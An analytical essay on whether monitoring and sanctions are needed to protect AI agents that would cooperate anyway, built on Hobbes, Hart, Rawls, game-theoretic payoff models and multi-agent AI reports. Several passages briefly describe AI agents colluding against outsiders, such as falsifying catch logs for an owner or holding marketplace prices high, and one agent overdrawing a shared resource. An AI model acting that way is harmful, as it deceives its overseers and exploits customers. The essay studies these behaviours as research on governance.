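# Whether monitoring is needed to secure cooperation from AI systems that would cooperate anyway

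## The question and the two games behind it

Groups with a shared rule usually have ways to check whether members keep it and to penalise those who do not. The familiar reason is that some members would otherwise break the rule. A less familiar reason is that members who would gladly keep it may not do so unless they can trust the rest to keep it too, or may keep it and lose out when others break it. Philosophers and economists have long discussed this need for trust in connection with taxes, pastures and the law. It now matters for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a step, takes it, observes the result and goes on to the next. Would such agents need monitoring even if most of them would keep to the rules without it?

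In GovSim, a simulation in which language models manage a common resource, five agents fish one lake for twelve months. The lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's fishing doubles, up to a ceiling of 100. In a run that *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports, each agent took 10 tons in the first month, which left 50 tons to grow back to 100. Each agent had reached that figure by working out an equal share of what the lake could regrow, without any agent proposing it to the others.

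Now suppose that four of the agents would take 10 tons every month unprompted, but nobody can be sure of the fifth. In the first month, the fifth takes 30 tons, three times as much as each of the others. The lake falls to 30 tons and recovers only to 60. If the group then holds the lake at that level, each agent can take 6 tons a month, so the four restrained agents end the year with 76 tons each instead of 120. Their loss is exploitation, meaning that another agent took the benefit of their restraint and did not return it.

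Watching all five agents would have helped only if somebody acted on the record of their catches, or if the agents behaved differently because they knew the record existed.

### Monitoring, sanction and prevention

Monitoring means observing what agents do so that someone can find breaches. It becomes enforcement only when a consequence follows. One such consequence is a sanction, a cost that somebody imposes on an agent for breaking a rule, such as a month's ban from the lake. A sanction deters an agent when it weighs taking 30 tons now against the ban and chooses to stop at 10. Prevention works regardless of what the agent would choose, as when a gate closes after each agent's tenth ton.

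In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an office version of the lake, in which a team of agents shares a pool of online-service credits that refills each day. If agents draw freely, the pool runs out well before the refill and every task stalls, including those of agents that used the service modestly. The remedies that Reid and colleagues list include quotas built into the infrastructure. They class these as "prevention", but they use the word for anything that acts before a failure, including reputation records, which work by giving agents a reason to behave. The narrower sense is more useful here because it covers only measures that work whatever the agents' motives.

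If prevention were always available, the question would mostly go away. The gate has to measure what each agent takes, but nobody needs to know whether the fifth agent is greedy. Prevention does require someone to specify the bad act in advance and be able to block it. A ration that varies with need is harder to protect because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent competing for a resource can misreport its need. Sanctions are also difficult to use on AI agents. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal or liability does not deter them, so a penalty may have to fall on the firm or person behind the agent.

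Enforcement could have two roles at the lake. Its motive role would be to give the fifth agent a reason to stop at 10 tons. Its guarantee role would be to protect or reassure the four that would stop there anyway. The dispute is over whether the guarantee role alone justifies monitoring when many of the agents need no threat.

### What counts as cooperation

Cooperation here means keeping to rules or agreements that benefit everyone they affect, when doing so involves some loss or risk to oneself. If the five agents agreed to take 15 tons each and write 10 in the log that the lake's owner reads, they would be helping one another, perhaps with considerable trust. This would not count as cooperation, because the agreement would not benefit the owner.

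Writers on AI often draw this line differently. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as "cooperative behavior that is undesired", which makes it a kind of cooperation, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) does much the same. The definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) fits the lake case better. It describes collusion as secret collaboration to get around the rules or aims of a system's designer, benefiting the colluders at others' expense.

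The choice of words matters because a group of colluders can have the same payoffs as a group of honest cooperators. The payoff table leaves out the people who lose. Reid and colleagues give the example of sales agents in an online marketplace. Each agent finds that its rivals match any price cut and often follow a price rise, so prices settle well above the competitive level and customers pay more. A guarantee that no agent will undercut the others would harm those customers.

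### Two payoff tables

Take two agents, each of which either cooperates or defects. In each cell, the row agent's payoff comes before the column agent's. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 4 points and cooperating yields 3. If the other agent defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting therefore always yields one point more, but two agents who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

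The name comes from a story that the political philosopher John Rawls retells. In Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, two prisoners under separate questioning get a year each if both stay silent and five years each if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. (Guilty prisoners who keep silent together are colluding, by the definition above. The arithmetic is the same either way.)

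The assurance game, or stag hunt, changes one payoff. The lone defector gets 2 instead of 4:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the assurance game, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter's best choice depends on what the other will do. If the other cooperates, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 2; if the other defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium when neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both defect. The assurance game has two, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect. So an agent in the assurance game may prefer mutual cooperation to every other outcome and still defect because it doubts that the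 other will cooperate.

A sanction can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. A penalty of 2 on anyone who defects against a cooperator does this by reducing the defector's payoff from 4 to 2. If the penalty also applies when both players defect, they each get −1, and each then does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Which table fits the lake depends on what happens after the raid. Suppose the fifth agent takes its 30 tons in the first month. If the lake then stays at 60 tons, that agent ends the year with 96 tons, fewer than the 120 it would have had by sticking to the quota. Raiding leaves it worse off, as in the assurance game. If all five instead help the lake recover by taking only 2 tons each in the second month and 10 a month from then on, the raider finishes with 132 tons and the others with 112. The raider then gains from the raid, as in the prisoner's dilemma,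 because the others helped to repair the damage. An agent whose user needs fish this month and will switch it off afterwards only has to compare 30 tons with 10.

Reid and colleagues describe overusing a shared resource as individually rational, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. Runge (1981), in *Common Property Externalities*, a study of traditional grazing, argued that the "tragedy of the commons" is instead an assurance problem, in which each user decides without knowing what the others will do. *Co-ordinated contributions*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), also uses the assurance game for tasks that need a critical amount of effort, such as protecting fish breeding grounds or guarding coastal waters against mechanised boats. The assurance game is plausible for those tasks, but Runge's claim seems too strong for commons in general, since the same lake can give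 either game.

### Kinds of agent

The numbers in a payoff table can stand for just fish or money, or for everything that affects an agent's choice. In the second case, two agents with the same fish at stake may be playing different games. An agent that cares only about its catch may value lone defection at 4, while one that also cares about the rule or the other agent's loss may value it at 2. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, treats this change in preferences as one way to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, citing the "warm glow" that some people get from contributing.

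An opportunist defects whenever it expects to gain by it. A willing cooperator would cooperate without any threat of sanction, at least if others do too. Willing cooperators can be conditional, cooperating only if they expect enough others to, or unconditional, cooperating whatever the others do. Neither table fits the unconditional cooperator, for which cooperating must rank higher in both columns. These labels describe conduct and don't imply that an AI system has feelings about fairness. One month of cooperation isn't enough to identify a type, because in the assurance game even an opportunist cooperates if it expects the other player to, since its payoff is then 3 rather than 2.

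The problem is harder when willing cooperators and opportunists act side by side and nobody can tell them apart in advance. A believable guarantee that others will comply can change what conditional cooperators do. Unconditional cooperators would cooperate without it, although it may spare them a loss. Opportunists in a prisoner's dilemma have no reason to comply just because everyone else does. Manolatos (2018), in *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy*, finds both reactions in Rawls: citizens may stop contributing because they suspect that others have stopped, or because they believe that they will benefit regardless. Reassurance helps with the suspicion, but without a penalty behind it, it may encourage free-riding.

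### Isolation and assurance

The economist Amartya Sen separated these difficulties into an "isolation paradox" and an "assurance problem" in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper about how much a society should save. In Hammond's restatement, the isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. In the assurance problem, cooperating is a player's best choice if and only if all the others cooperate.

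That condition is severe. In the lake example, a single doubtful agent is enough to make the other four abandon the quota. Rawls says more loosely that people with a sense of justice do their share when they believe that "others, or sufficiently many of them" will do theirs. How much a guarantee has to cover depends heavily on how many are sufficient. Sometimes the group does not need everyone to cooperate. Hammond's example is voting, where beyond a certain turnout the burden of another vote outweighs its benefit.

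Rawls adopted Sen's distinction and turned it into two tasks for a group. The isolation problem is to recognise situations in which separate, individually rational decisions leave everyone worse off, and to work out which binding agreement would be best for all. The assurance problem arises once there is an agreement, because each party's willingness to contribute depends on the others contributing, so each needs to know that the others are keeping to the agreement.

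Rawls remarks that his prisoners' problem would be solved if they shared the knowledge that both were utilitarians, or that both accepted his principles of justice. On his own numbers, a strict utilitarian could stay silent without that knowledge. She wants the fewest total years in prison for the two of them, and silence leads to a total of either 2 or 10, while confession always leads to 10. A prisoner who is willing to stay silent only if the other does too needs more than good will. He also needs to know what the other will do, because if he wrongly trusts the other to stay silent, he serves ten years instead of five. Rawls thought that in a large community, sanctions had to make up for the lack of such knowledge, even among just people.

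### Why the question arises now

An organisation that runs every agent in a system can avoid much of this by giving them all the same goal. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, agents with identical goals can coordinate easily if they can communicate, because one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, and none gains by lying. They can still fail if they follow different conventions, and punishing greed would not fix that. In a driving simulation in the same report, one model trained on American rules and another trained on Indian rules failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

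Agents from different developers, working for different users, do not share a goal by default, and no single operator can give them one. Reid and colleagues expect an organisation that configures its agents to respect a shared resource to lose out quickly to organisations that do not, and conclude that voluntary restraint is not an effective answer. This is mostly a forecast. They also found that in mid-2026 firms rarely connected agents to one another by design. Most agents did internal work that people or software could check, or dealt with outsiders under tight limits, although consumers' own agents were starting to use companies' services.

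Researchers are nevertheless treating the shared setting as a problem in its own right. A 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, describes the tools and finite resources that agents share as "artificial commons". It argues that agents which each respond appropriately to people can still produce harmful results together, and it states that more punishment is not its main proposal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that greater capability should help agents that already share a goal, but may make results worse where agents' aims conflict with the outcome people want.

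## Sanctions as a motive and sanctions as a guarantee

The idea that a penalty can protect people who would behave well without it goes back at least to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagined people living without a government, a condition philosophers now call the state of nature. He argued that they could escape it only by giving one person or assembly, the sovereign, the power to punish. Some passages support his reputation for thinking that only fear keeps people to their word. In others, the sovereign's role is to make honesty safe for people already inclined to it.

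### The party who performs first

Suppose two farmers agree in spring that one will deliver grain in August and the other will repay him with a month's work in September. Hobbes calls this a covenant, an agreement that at least one side is trusted to carry out later. In chapter 14 (*Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Standard Ebooks edition), he writes that whoever goes first "has no assurance the other will perform after". He argues that promises are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger unless people fear some coercive power. In the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion therefore makes the covenant void, and a farmer who delivers anyway betrays himself to an enemy. Under a government that can force the second farmer to work, "that fear is no more reasonable", so the first farmer has to deliver.

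The sovereign gives the farmer who owes the work a reason to do it, since he will be punished if he doesn't. The farmer with the grain was already willing to cooperate, and can now do so without being cheated. But he is safer only if the other farmer fears the punishment.

Later in chapter 14, Hobbes says that only two things in human nature could strengthen promises, fear of the consequences of breaking them and pride in not needing to break them. He thinks such pride is "too rarely found to be presumed on", especially among people who pursue wealth, command or sensual pleasure. Since he takes these to be most of mankind, he relies on fear. Sanctions here give people their motive to cooperate, and Hobbes estimates that few would cooperate willingly.

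### The Fool and the prey

Hobbes's plainest statement of sanctions as a motive is in Chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*. He says a coercive power must compel everyone equally to keep their covenants, through terror of a punishment greater than the benefit they expect from breaking them. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator brings one extra point, so any penalty over 1 point would be enough if every breach were punished. If the sovereign catches only half of the breaches, the penalty has to exceed 2 points.

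Hobbes then answers an opportunist he calls the Fool, who asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it pays. His answer covers only cases where the other party has already performed or some power can compel performance, because he does not count promises where neither side has any security as covenants. First, he argues that an action that can be expected to ruin you isn't reasonable just because luck might turn it to your benefit. Second, nobody survives the state of nature without allies, and allies will not knowingly take in or keep a person who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. The Fool can stay among them only through their mistakes, which he cannot sensibly count on.

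Hobbes's reply to the Fool is strong if the Fool gets caught, but much weaker if he breaks faith in secret. Hobbes assumes that breaking a covenant amounts to declaring that one thinks the breach reasonable, but the Fool's allies learn this only if they discover the breach. So his reply depends on how well people monitor one another. It also relies on exclusion from the group, a sanction that needs no sovereign.

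The guarantee role appears near the end of the same chapter. The laws of nature, Hobbes's name for rules such as keeping promises and treating others as equals, always oblige people to want them to take effect, but not always to act on them, so Hobbes is asking people to be conditional cooperators. A person who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". A person who has enough security that others will keep the rules, and still breaks them, is seeking war.

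Hobbes also distinguishes the justice of people from the justice of their actions. A just man takes care that all his actions are just. An unjust man may do the same things out of fear, but Hobbes refuses to call him just, because apparent benefit governs his will. An observer who sees only that both men paid their debts cannot tell which one is just.

Hobbes also says that people who are willing to keep the rules can still disagree about whether somebody did something and whether it broke a rule, so they need an arbitrator with no stake in the outcome. Even a group of only willing cooperators would therefore have a use for records of what its members did, to settle disputes rather than to deter anyone.

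### Covenants without the sword

Hobbes's most famous line on the subject is in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". The rest of the sentence is about protection, although people quote the line as a remark about motives. Hobbes adds that such covenants have no strength to make anyone secure, and in the next sentence he says that each person keeps the laws of nature when he has the will to and "when he can do it safely". As a motive, sanctions supply the will where it is missing, and as a guarantee they supply the safety. Chapter 18 puts both roles in a single sentence, which in the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's modernised *Leviathan* (2007) reads that covenants have no force to constrain or protect anyone except what they get from the public sword.

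Hobbes also says in Chapter 17 that if a great multitude could agree to observe justice without a common power to keep them in awe, then all mankind could do so too, and there would be no need for government, because there would be "Peace without subjection". He is imagining people who all actually observe justice. He doesn't discuss here people who would observe it if they trusted each other, so the passage leaves open whether willing people need enforcement as a guarantee.

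Critics of Hobbes complained that his theory made everyone wicked. In the preface to *De Cive*, an earlier book that came out in English in 1651, he replied that it did not have to. Even in a mixed population where the wicked were fewer than the righteous, "we cannot distinguish them", so the most honest people must also suspect others and defend themselves. As evidence, he pointed out that even in well-governed states people travel armed, lock their doors against fellow citizens and lock their chests against their servants. He meant this to show how far people distrust each other, but it also shows that laws and punishments had left a good deal of that distrust in place.

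### Which game did Hobbes describe?

Philosophers have tried to settle what Hobbes thought the sovereign was for by asking which game best models the state of nature. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler, 2009) reviews the main answers and defends the assurance game. David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan*, read the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma played once, while Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton read it as one that the same people play repeatedly.

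The one-shot reading fits the passages on fear. If punishment has to exceed the benefit of breaking a covenant, then breaking it must bring a benefit, as defecting does in the prisoner's dilemma. The reading also fits the claim that words are too weak to restrain avarice. On this reading, the sovereign's role is almost entirely to give people a motive to keep their covenants.

Hobbes's reply to the Fool doesn't fit a one-shot prisoner's dilemma well, because in that game the Fool is right. Once the grain is in the barn, the second farmer does best by staying at home. Repetition gives Hobbes an answer, because it can make betrayal the worse choice. If each round of the prisoner's dilemma above has an even chance of being followed by another, two players who cooperate until the other defects, and never again after that, can expect 6 points each. Someone who always defects against such a partner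 can expect only 5, with 4 from the first round and 1 from later ones. Kavka made a related argument against the idea that everyone in the state of nature should strike first. An attacker, he argued, marks himself as especially dangerous and invites the others to eliminate him.

According to Moehler, Hampton argues that the state of nature is a war, even though people would gain from cooperating in the long run, because they give too little weight to later benefits. Hobbes's remarks about anger and ambition support her. Moehler accepts that some people make this mistake, but objects that far-sighted people would still hold back from cooperating, even if they believed that others were far-sighted too, because they would lack assurance about what the others would do.

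Moehler's textual case starts from the difference between two of Hobbes's laws of nature. One requires people to lay down their right to everything, provided that others do so too, and the other requires them to keep their covenants. A person in the state of nature must want to keep a covenant, but he has to act on it only once the other side has performed. That pattern matches the assurance game, where a player who sees the other cooperate does best by cooperating. In Moehler's version, mutual cooperation is worth 4, defecting against a cooperator 3, mutual defection 0, and cooperating alone −2, so a player does better by cooperating only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

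Moehler gives the Fool a separate payoff table. The Fool expects 6 points from free-riding undetected and −2 if the sovereign catches and kills him. Moehler calculates that if the Fool puts the chance of detection at three in eight, free-riding is worth 3 points to him on average. That is less than the 4 points for cooperating, so his prisoner's dilemma becomes the assurance game. Any chance of detection above one in four would also bring the average below 4. Moehler concludes that the sovereign must punish every defection by a Fool, if necessary with exclusion or death.

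The repeated reading and the assurance reading are more alike than the dispute suggests. With an even chance of another round, two permanent defectors expect 2 points each, and a player who starts out cooperating with a permanent defector expects 1. The totals of 6, 5, 2 and 1 are in the same order as the payoffs in the assurance game. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile for people who expect it from each other, but they can't tell from repetition alone whether to expect it.

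Moehler seems right about people who want peace but doubt their neighbours, and Gauthier's payoff table seems right about the people they are worried about. Using one table for everyone means choosing between these accounts, which Hobbes did not do. He wrote about people who keep their covenants and become prey to others, and about people who will break theirs unless they are frightened into keeping them. *De Cive* describes both kinds living side by side.

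### Hart's willing majority

Three centuries later, the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the best-known account of sanctions as a guarantee. In *Laws and Morals*, chapter 9 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he asks which rules any society must have if its members want to survive. He answers from five facts about people: they are vulnerable to attack, roughly equal in strength, limited in their altruism, short of resources, and limited in understanding and strength of will. He places human altruism between that of angels, who would not need rules against harming one another, and that of devils, who could not keep them.

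Hart derives the need for sanctions from the last of the five facts. Most people, he says, can see that mutual restraint benefits them, and they obey for various reasons, including calculation, concern for others and respect for the rules themselves. But not everyone has the foresight or good will to do so, and some will try to enjoy the system's benefits without submitting to it. Except in very small, close-knit societies, it would be folly to submit without an organisation that coerces such people. Sanctions are therefore necessary "not as the normal motive for obedience, but as a guarantee" that people who would obey voluntarily do not lose out to those who would not.

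Hart accepts that sanctions also serve as a motive. In the same passage he says that everyone is sometimes tempted and that, without detection and punishment, many would give in. Some of those many must belong to the majority who usually cooperate willingly. A person may keep a rule gladly for years and still need the threat of punishment on one occasion, so "willing cooperator" describes someone in a particular situation and may not always apply to them.

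Hart adds that sanctions in turn depend on voluntary cooperation, because a society can coerce the unwilling only if enough people willingly support the rules and help enforce them. Coercion also works only because no individual is strong enough to dominate the rest for long. If some people were vastly more powerful than others, Hart writes, sanctions could not succeed, and using them would be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to suppress. He presents all this as true of human beings as they happen to be, so it applies to other kinds of agent only where the same facts hold.

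### Rawls and the penalty that nobody pays

Rawls goes further than Hart by considering a society without malefactors. Section 38 of *A Theory of Justice* describes a well-ordered society, whose members share a sense of justice, want to keep to their arrangements and know this about each other. They may still suspect one another of not doing their part, and as people become aware that such suspicion tempts everyone to hold back, the scheme may collapse. The suspicion is worse when the rules have no official interpretation, because people can then easily find excuses for breaking them. Rawls gives the example of income tax, which he finds it hard to imagine succeeding on a voluntary basis even in a nearly ideal society.

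A public system of penalties removes the grounds for suspicion. Rawls concludes that for this reason alone a coercive sovereign is presumably always necessary, though the penalties need not be severe and "may never need to be imposed". He calls this claim and the reasoning behind it "Hobbes's thesis". The name gives Hobbes too much credit. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes treats fear as the cure for unruly passions, and Rawls elsewhere calls the state of nature the classic prisoner's dilemma. The thesis is closer to Hobbes's remarks about the first performer and the prey.

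If every citizen is just, a penalty deters nobody, but it still reassures citizens because they are not certain of each other. I may think that my neighbour is probably honest, but the penalty gives him a reason to pay his tax even if I am wrong. Rawls says at one point that general belief in the sovereign's effectiveness may be enough. But if nobody has been punished, that may be because nobody cheated or because nobody checked. Unless citizens have some evidence that the tax office would notice a false return, the lack of punishments gives them little reason for confidence. Monitoring may therefore have to continue in a society that no longer uses sanctions.

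### The argument in steps

Hobbes, Hart and Rawls differ over how bad people are, but a common argument runs through all three:

1. Many members of a group would keep its rules without any threat, at least if others did.
2. Some members would break the rules when they expected to gain, or the rest have reason to fear so, and nobody can tell in advance who they are.
3. When some members break the rules, those who keep them either bear a loss or stop keeping them.
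4. Monitoring backed by sanctions would prevent enough breaches, and the willing would know it.
5. No cheaper measure would protect the willing as well.
6. Enforcement would cost less than the losses it prevents.

So the group has reason to monitor and sanction, even though many of its members need no threat.

The claim that many people cooperate willingly is easy to miss, because Hart states it as obvious and Hobbes mostly denies it. If there were no willing cooperators to protect, enforcement might still be worthwhile, but only for its effect on motives. Hart would add that there would also be nobody to run it. Neither writer estimates how many willing cooperators there are. Hobbes offers observations about locked doors, and Hart offers what he calls truisms.

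The opposite problem arises when a very large majority is willing to cooperate. Hobbes says in *De Cive* that the honest must be on guard even if the wicked are few, but this doesn't always seem to follow. Suppose that one person in ten is certain to defect and the other nine trust each other enough to cooperate. With Moehler's numbers, cooperating with a stranger is then worth 3.4 points on average and defecting 2.7, so an honest person should take the risk of cooperating. Hobbes's conclusion does follow if a single defector can do enormous harm, which may be the case when one's life is at stake. Rawls's conclusion requires only that people be suspicious of each other, even if none of them is wicked.

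Some shared projects succeed without everyone's help, so not every breach hurts willing cooperators enough to matter. When breaches do hurt them, the reason to protect unconditional cooperators is fairness, since they would cooperate even without protection.

A penalty reassures people who are willing to cooperate only if they believe that the offenders they worry about will be detected and punished. They must also have nothing to fear from whoever administers it. According to course notes on Hobbes from Pomona College, the sovereign must be frightening enough to deter crime, so that subjects can live without attacking each other first, but nobody would agree to create a power that simply continued the war between them. On this interpretation, the sovereign reassures its subjects by using violence only against people who break the law and only to the extent the law prescribes. Hobbes gives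 subjects no way to enforce this limit, since he holds that they can never justly punish a sovereign.

Cooperators can sometimes be protected by simpler means than organized sanctions. Hart exempts small, close-knit societies from needing such sanctions. In Hobbes's reply to the Fool, the Fool's allies expel him without any sovereign. A gate like the one at the lake can sometimes prevent the breach. Whether larger groups can manage without a central enforcer is a separate dispute.

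Rawls says that citizens designing a constitution must weigh two disadvantages of penalties: the expense of running the enforcement agency, and the chance that it will wrongly interfere with an innocent person's freedom. Setting up the agency is rational only if these disadvantages are smaller than the loss of liberty from instability. His thesis that a sovereign is presumably always necessary therefore depends on a comparison that he describes but does not carry out. Both disadvantages fall partly on citizens who would comply willingly, since they help pay for the agency and may be wrongly accused.

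### Schauer's objection

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer challenged Hart's picture of voluntary obedience in *The Force of Law* (2015). He distinguished obeying the law from merely doing what it requires. Most people refrain from murder because they think it wrong, and would do so even if no statute prohibited it. To find out how many people obey the law because it is the law, one has to look at cases where it requires something they would not otherwise do. Schauer thought that in such cases far fewer people comply without sanctions than Hart supposed, and that coercion explains much of the obedience that legal philosophers had credited to respect for law.

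The objection is a good argument against treating sanctions as a side issue. It does less damage to their role as a guarantee, because sanctions can motivate some people while reassuring others. One taxpayer pays because she fears an audit. Another would pay gladly, but only if he isn't the only one paying, and her fear of an audit helps assure him that he won't be. If nobody complied out of fear, the threat wouldn't protect him from people who would otherwise not pay.

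Someone who leaves her neighbour's property alone purely out of conscience is also a willing cooperator, whatever she thinks about the authority of law, so the shortage Schauer describes is not quite a shortage of willing cooperators. His point matters most for rules that conscience doesn't settle, such as how much tax to withhold or how many fish to take this month. Few people might comply with those rules without a threat, and Hart didn't give the evidence he needed to be confident that the majority would.

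### The exemption test

A thought experiment can separate a sanction's role as a motive from its role as a guarantee. Suppose a tax office promises some citizens who seem willing to pay that it will never audit or fine them, while everyone else remains liable. Only those who then stop paying needed the threat as a motive.

Continued payment does not show that enforcement influenced the people who passed, since they might have paid anyway. To find out, the office has to lift the threat from everybody else too and tell the exempt citizens it has done so. If they then stop paying, the threat to others had kept them cooperating, which is the guarantee role. If they keep paying, they are unconditional cooperators, at least for this amount.

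The test would be hard to run. The office doesn't yet know who would pay willingly, so it would have to choose people at random. They would have to believe the promise, because anyone who suspected a trap would behave as if the threat still applied. They might also pay for fear of their neighbours' disapproval, a sanction the office cannot remove. And the exemption would have to stay secret, because other taxpayers who learned of it would lose part of their own guarantee and might stop paying.

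Measuring only conduct also leaves out part of what enforcement does for people who would cooperate anyway. An unconditional cooperator keeps paying during the exemption, even after everyone else has stopped, so the test shows no effect on her. But once the others stop paying, she is funding services that they use for free. Measuring what the guarantee was worth to her requires comparing her losses with and without enforcement.

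## When a willing cooperator needs a guarantee

The exemption test is hard to run on taxpayers because nobody knows which of them would pay willingly. A model avoids this problem because the modeler decides what each agent wants. Even a very small model can quantify how much enforcement helps willing agents, whether they would otherwise hold back or cooperate and lose out.

### The threshold of one half

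Suppose agents in a large group meet in random pairs each round, and each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect before it knows what its partner will do. Some are opportunists with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, and the rest are willing cooperators with the assurance game payoffs. Defecting against a partner who cooperates is therefore worth 4 to an opportunist but only 2 to a willing cooperator. No agent can see its partner's type.

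Let *p* be the share of the other agents that a willing agent expects to cooperate. If it cooperates, it gets 3 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages 3*p*. If it defects, it gets 2 with probability *p* and 1 with probability 1 − *p*, which averages 1 + *p*. So it cooperates when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means it expects at least half of the others to cooperate (*p* ≥ 1/2). At exactly half, both choices average 1.5, and the agent is assumed to cooperate. Other payoffs would change the threshold; with Moehler's, it is two-thirds.

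As before, an opportunist's payoff is always exactly 1 higher from defecting than from cooperating. An expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) therefore deters opportunists if it is above 1, however many others cooperate. The threshold is constant because of the payoffs chosen here. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5, the expected fine would have to exceed 2 when everyone else cooperated.

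### When most agents are opportunists

In the first case, 40 percent of the agents are willing. The opportunists all defect, so at most 40 percent of the group can cooperate. Even a willing agent that trusted every other willing agent to cooperate would average 1.2 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting. So the willing agents defect too, and everyone gets 1. An observer would see only defection and might conclude that the group had no willing members.

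Now suppose that every defector faces an expected fine slightly above 1, and that the monitors make no mistakes. The opportunists and the willing agents all cooperate, and everyone gets 3. But the willing agents might also be cooperating out of fear, since the fine applies to them too.

Exempting the willing agents from the fine rules this out. The opportunists, who make up 60 percent of the group, still face the fine, so they still cooperate. Because they are already more than half the group, each willing agent does best by cooperating too, even though it could defect without penalty. The fine now influences the willing agents only through its effect on the opportunists, which isolates its role as a guarantee. That guarantee is worth 2 points a round to each willing agent.

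The opportunists gain just as much. Each would most like to be the only agent free to defect, but they are better off if all of them face a fine than if none do.

Weaker enforcement gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the fine reaches only one opportunist in five. The opportunists it reaches make up 12 percent of the group, so with the willing agents, up to 52 percent could cooperate. The willing agents can now cooperate and average 1.56, but they may still not do so. If a willing agent expects the others like it to defect, it can count on only 12 percent of the group to cooperate, and defecting is then the better choice.

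### When most agents are willing

In the second case, 70 percent of the agents are willing. If they trust one another to cooperate, each averages 2.1 by cooperating and would get 1.7 by defecting, so they cooperate without enforcement. The opportunists average 3.1. Error-free enforcement gives everyone 3, which is 0.9 more for each willing agent and 0.1 less for each opportunist. A willing agent should therefore be ready to give up to 0.9 a round for it.

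The table shows average payoffs per round for different shares of willing agents, assuming they trust one another whenever there are enough of them.

| Willing agents | Willing, no enforcement | Opportunists, no enforcement | Everyone, error-free enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Opportunists have a reason to favour enforcement until willing agents make up two-thirds of the group. Above that share, they do better by exploiting the others. Willing agents always gain from enforcement that is free and makes no errors, but the gain shrinks as opportunists become rarer, and is only 0.3 when 90 percent of the group is willing.

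The payoff to willing agents also jumps when they make up half the group. With 51 percent willing, each willing agent can average 1.53, and with 49 percent it gets 1. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a similar jump in a more elaborate model by Moon and Conitzer, where players on a social network hear about each other's defections. As conditions in that model gradually changed, the set of players who could sustain cooperation went abruptly from everyone to no one. A group near such a threshold could seem stable until a few more opportunists joined.

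Trust among the willing matters in the 70 percent group too. If each of them expected the others to hold back, they would all defect and get 1. Fining only the opportunists would not prevent this, because they make up just 30 percent of the group, and a willing agent needs half the group to cooperate before it will. Fining anyone who defects would prevent it, because cooperating would then be best whatever the others did. Rawls's society of just citizens is the extreme case, since it has no opportunists to fine.

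If the willing agents are unconditional cooperators instead, the results for the 70 percent group stay the same. They cooperate with or without enforcement, averaging 3 with it and 2.1 without it, so the guarantee changes only what they lose. In the 40 percent group, they would keep cooperating without enforcement and average 1.2, while the opportunists would average 2.2. The guarantee would be worth 1.8 to each cooperator. Even without it, they would get slightly more than the 1 point that conditional cooperators got, because they benefit whenever they meet one another.

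All of this assumes that agents meet as strangers. Agents that deal with the same partner repeatedly can learn whom to trust, and may then need less monitoring. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as a rule for checking a partner less once it has cooperated often enough. When checking reduced an agent's payoff, agents that followed this rule could sustain more cooperation in games with a strong temptation to defect.

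### When monitors make mistakes

Suppose that the monitors catch half of all defections but also report 5 percent of cooperators by mistake, and everyone they report pays the fine. Defecting gains 1, so the fine deters opportunists only if defecting raises the amount they expect to pay by more than 1. With a fine of 2.2, a defector expects to pay 1.10 and a cooperator 0.11. Defecting adds only 0.99 to the expected fine, so opportunists still defect, even though a defector's expected fine exceeds the gain. With a fine of 2.4, a defector expects to pay 1.20 and a cooperator 0.12, so defecting adds 1.08 and opportunists stop.

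In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) credit the economist Ivan Png with the general rule that failing to catch offenders and convicting innocent people both weaken deterrence. Both errors shrink the difference between the fines people expect if they offend and the fines they expect if they don't, and that difference is what deters them.

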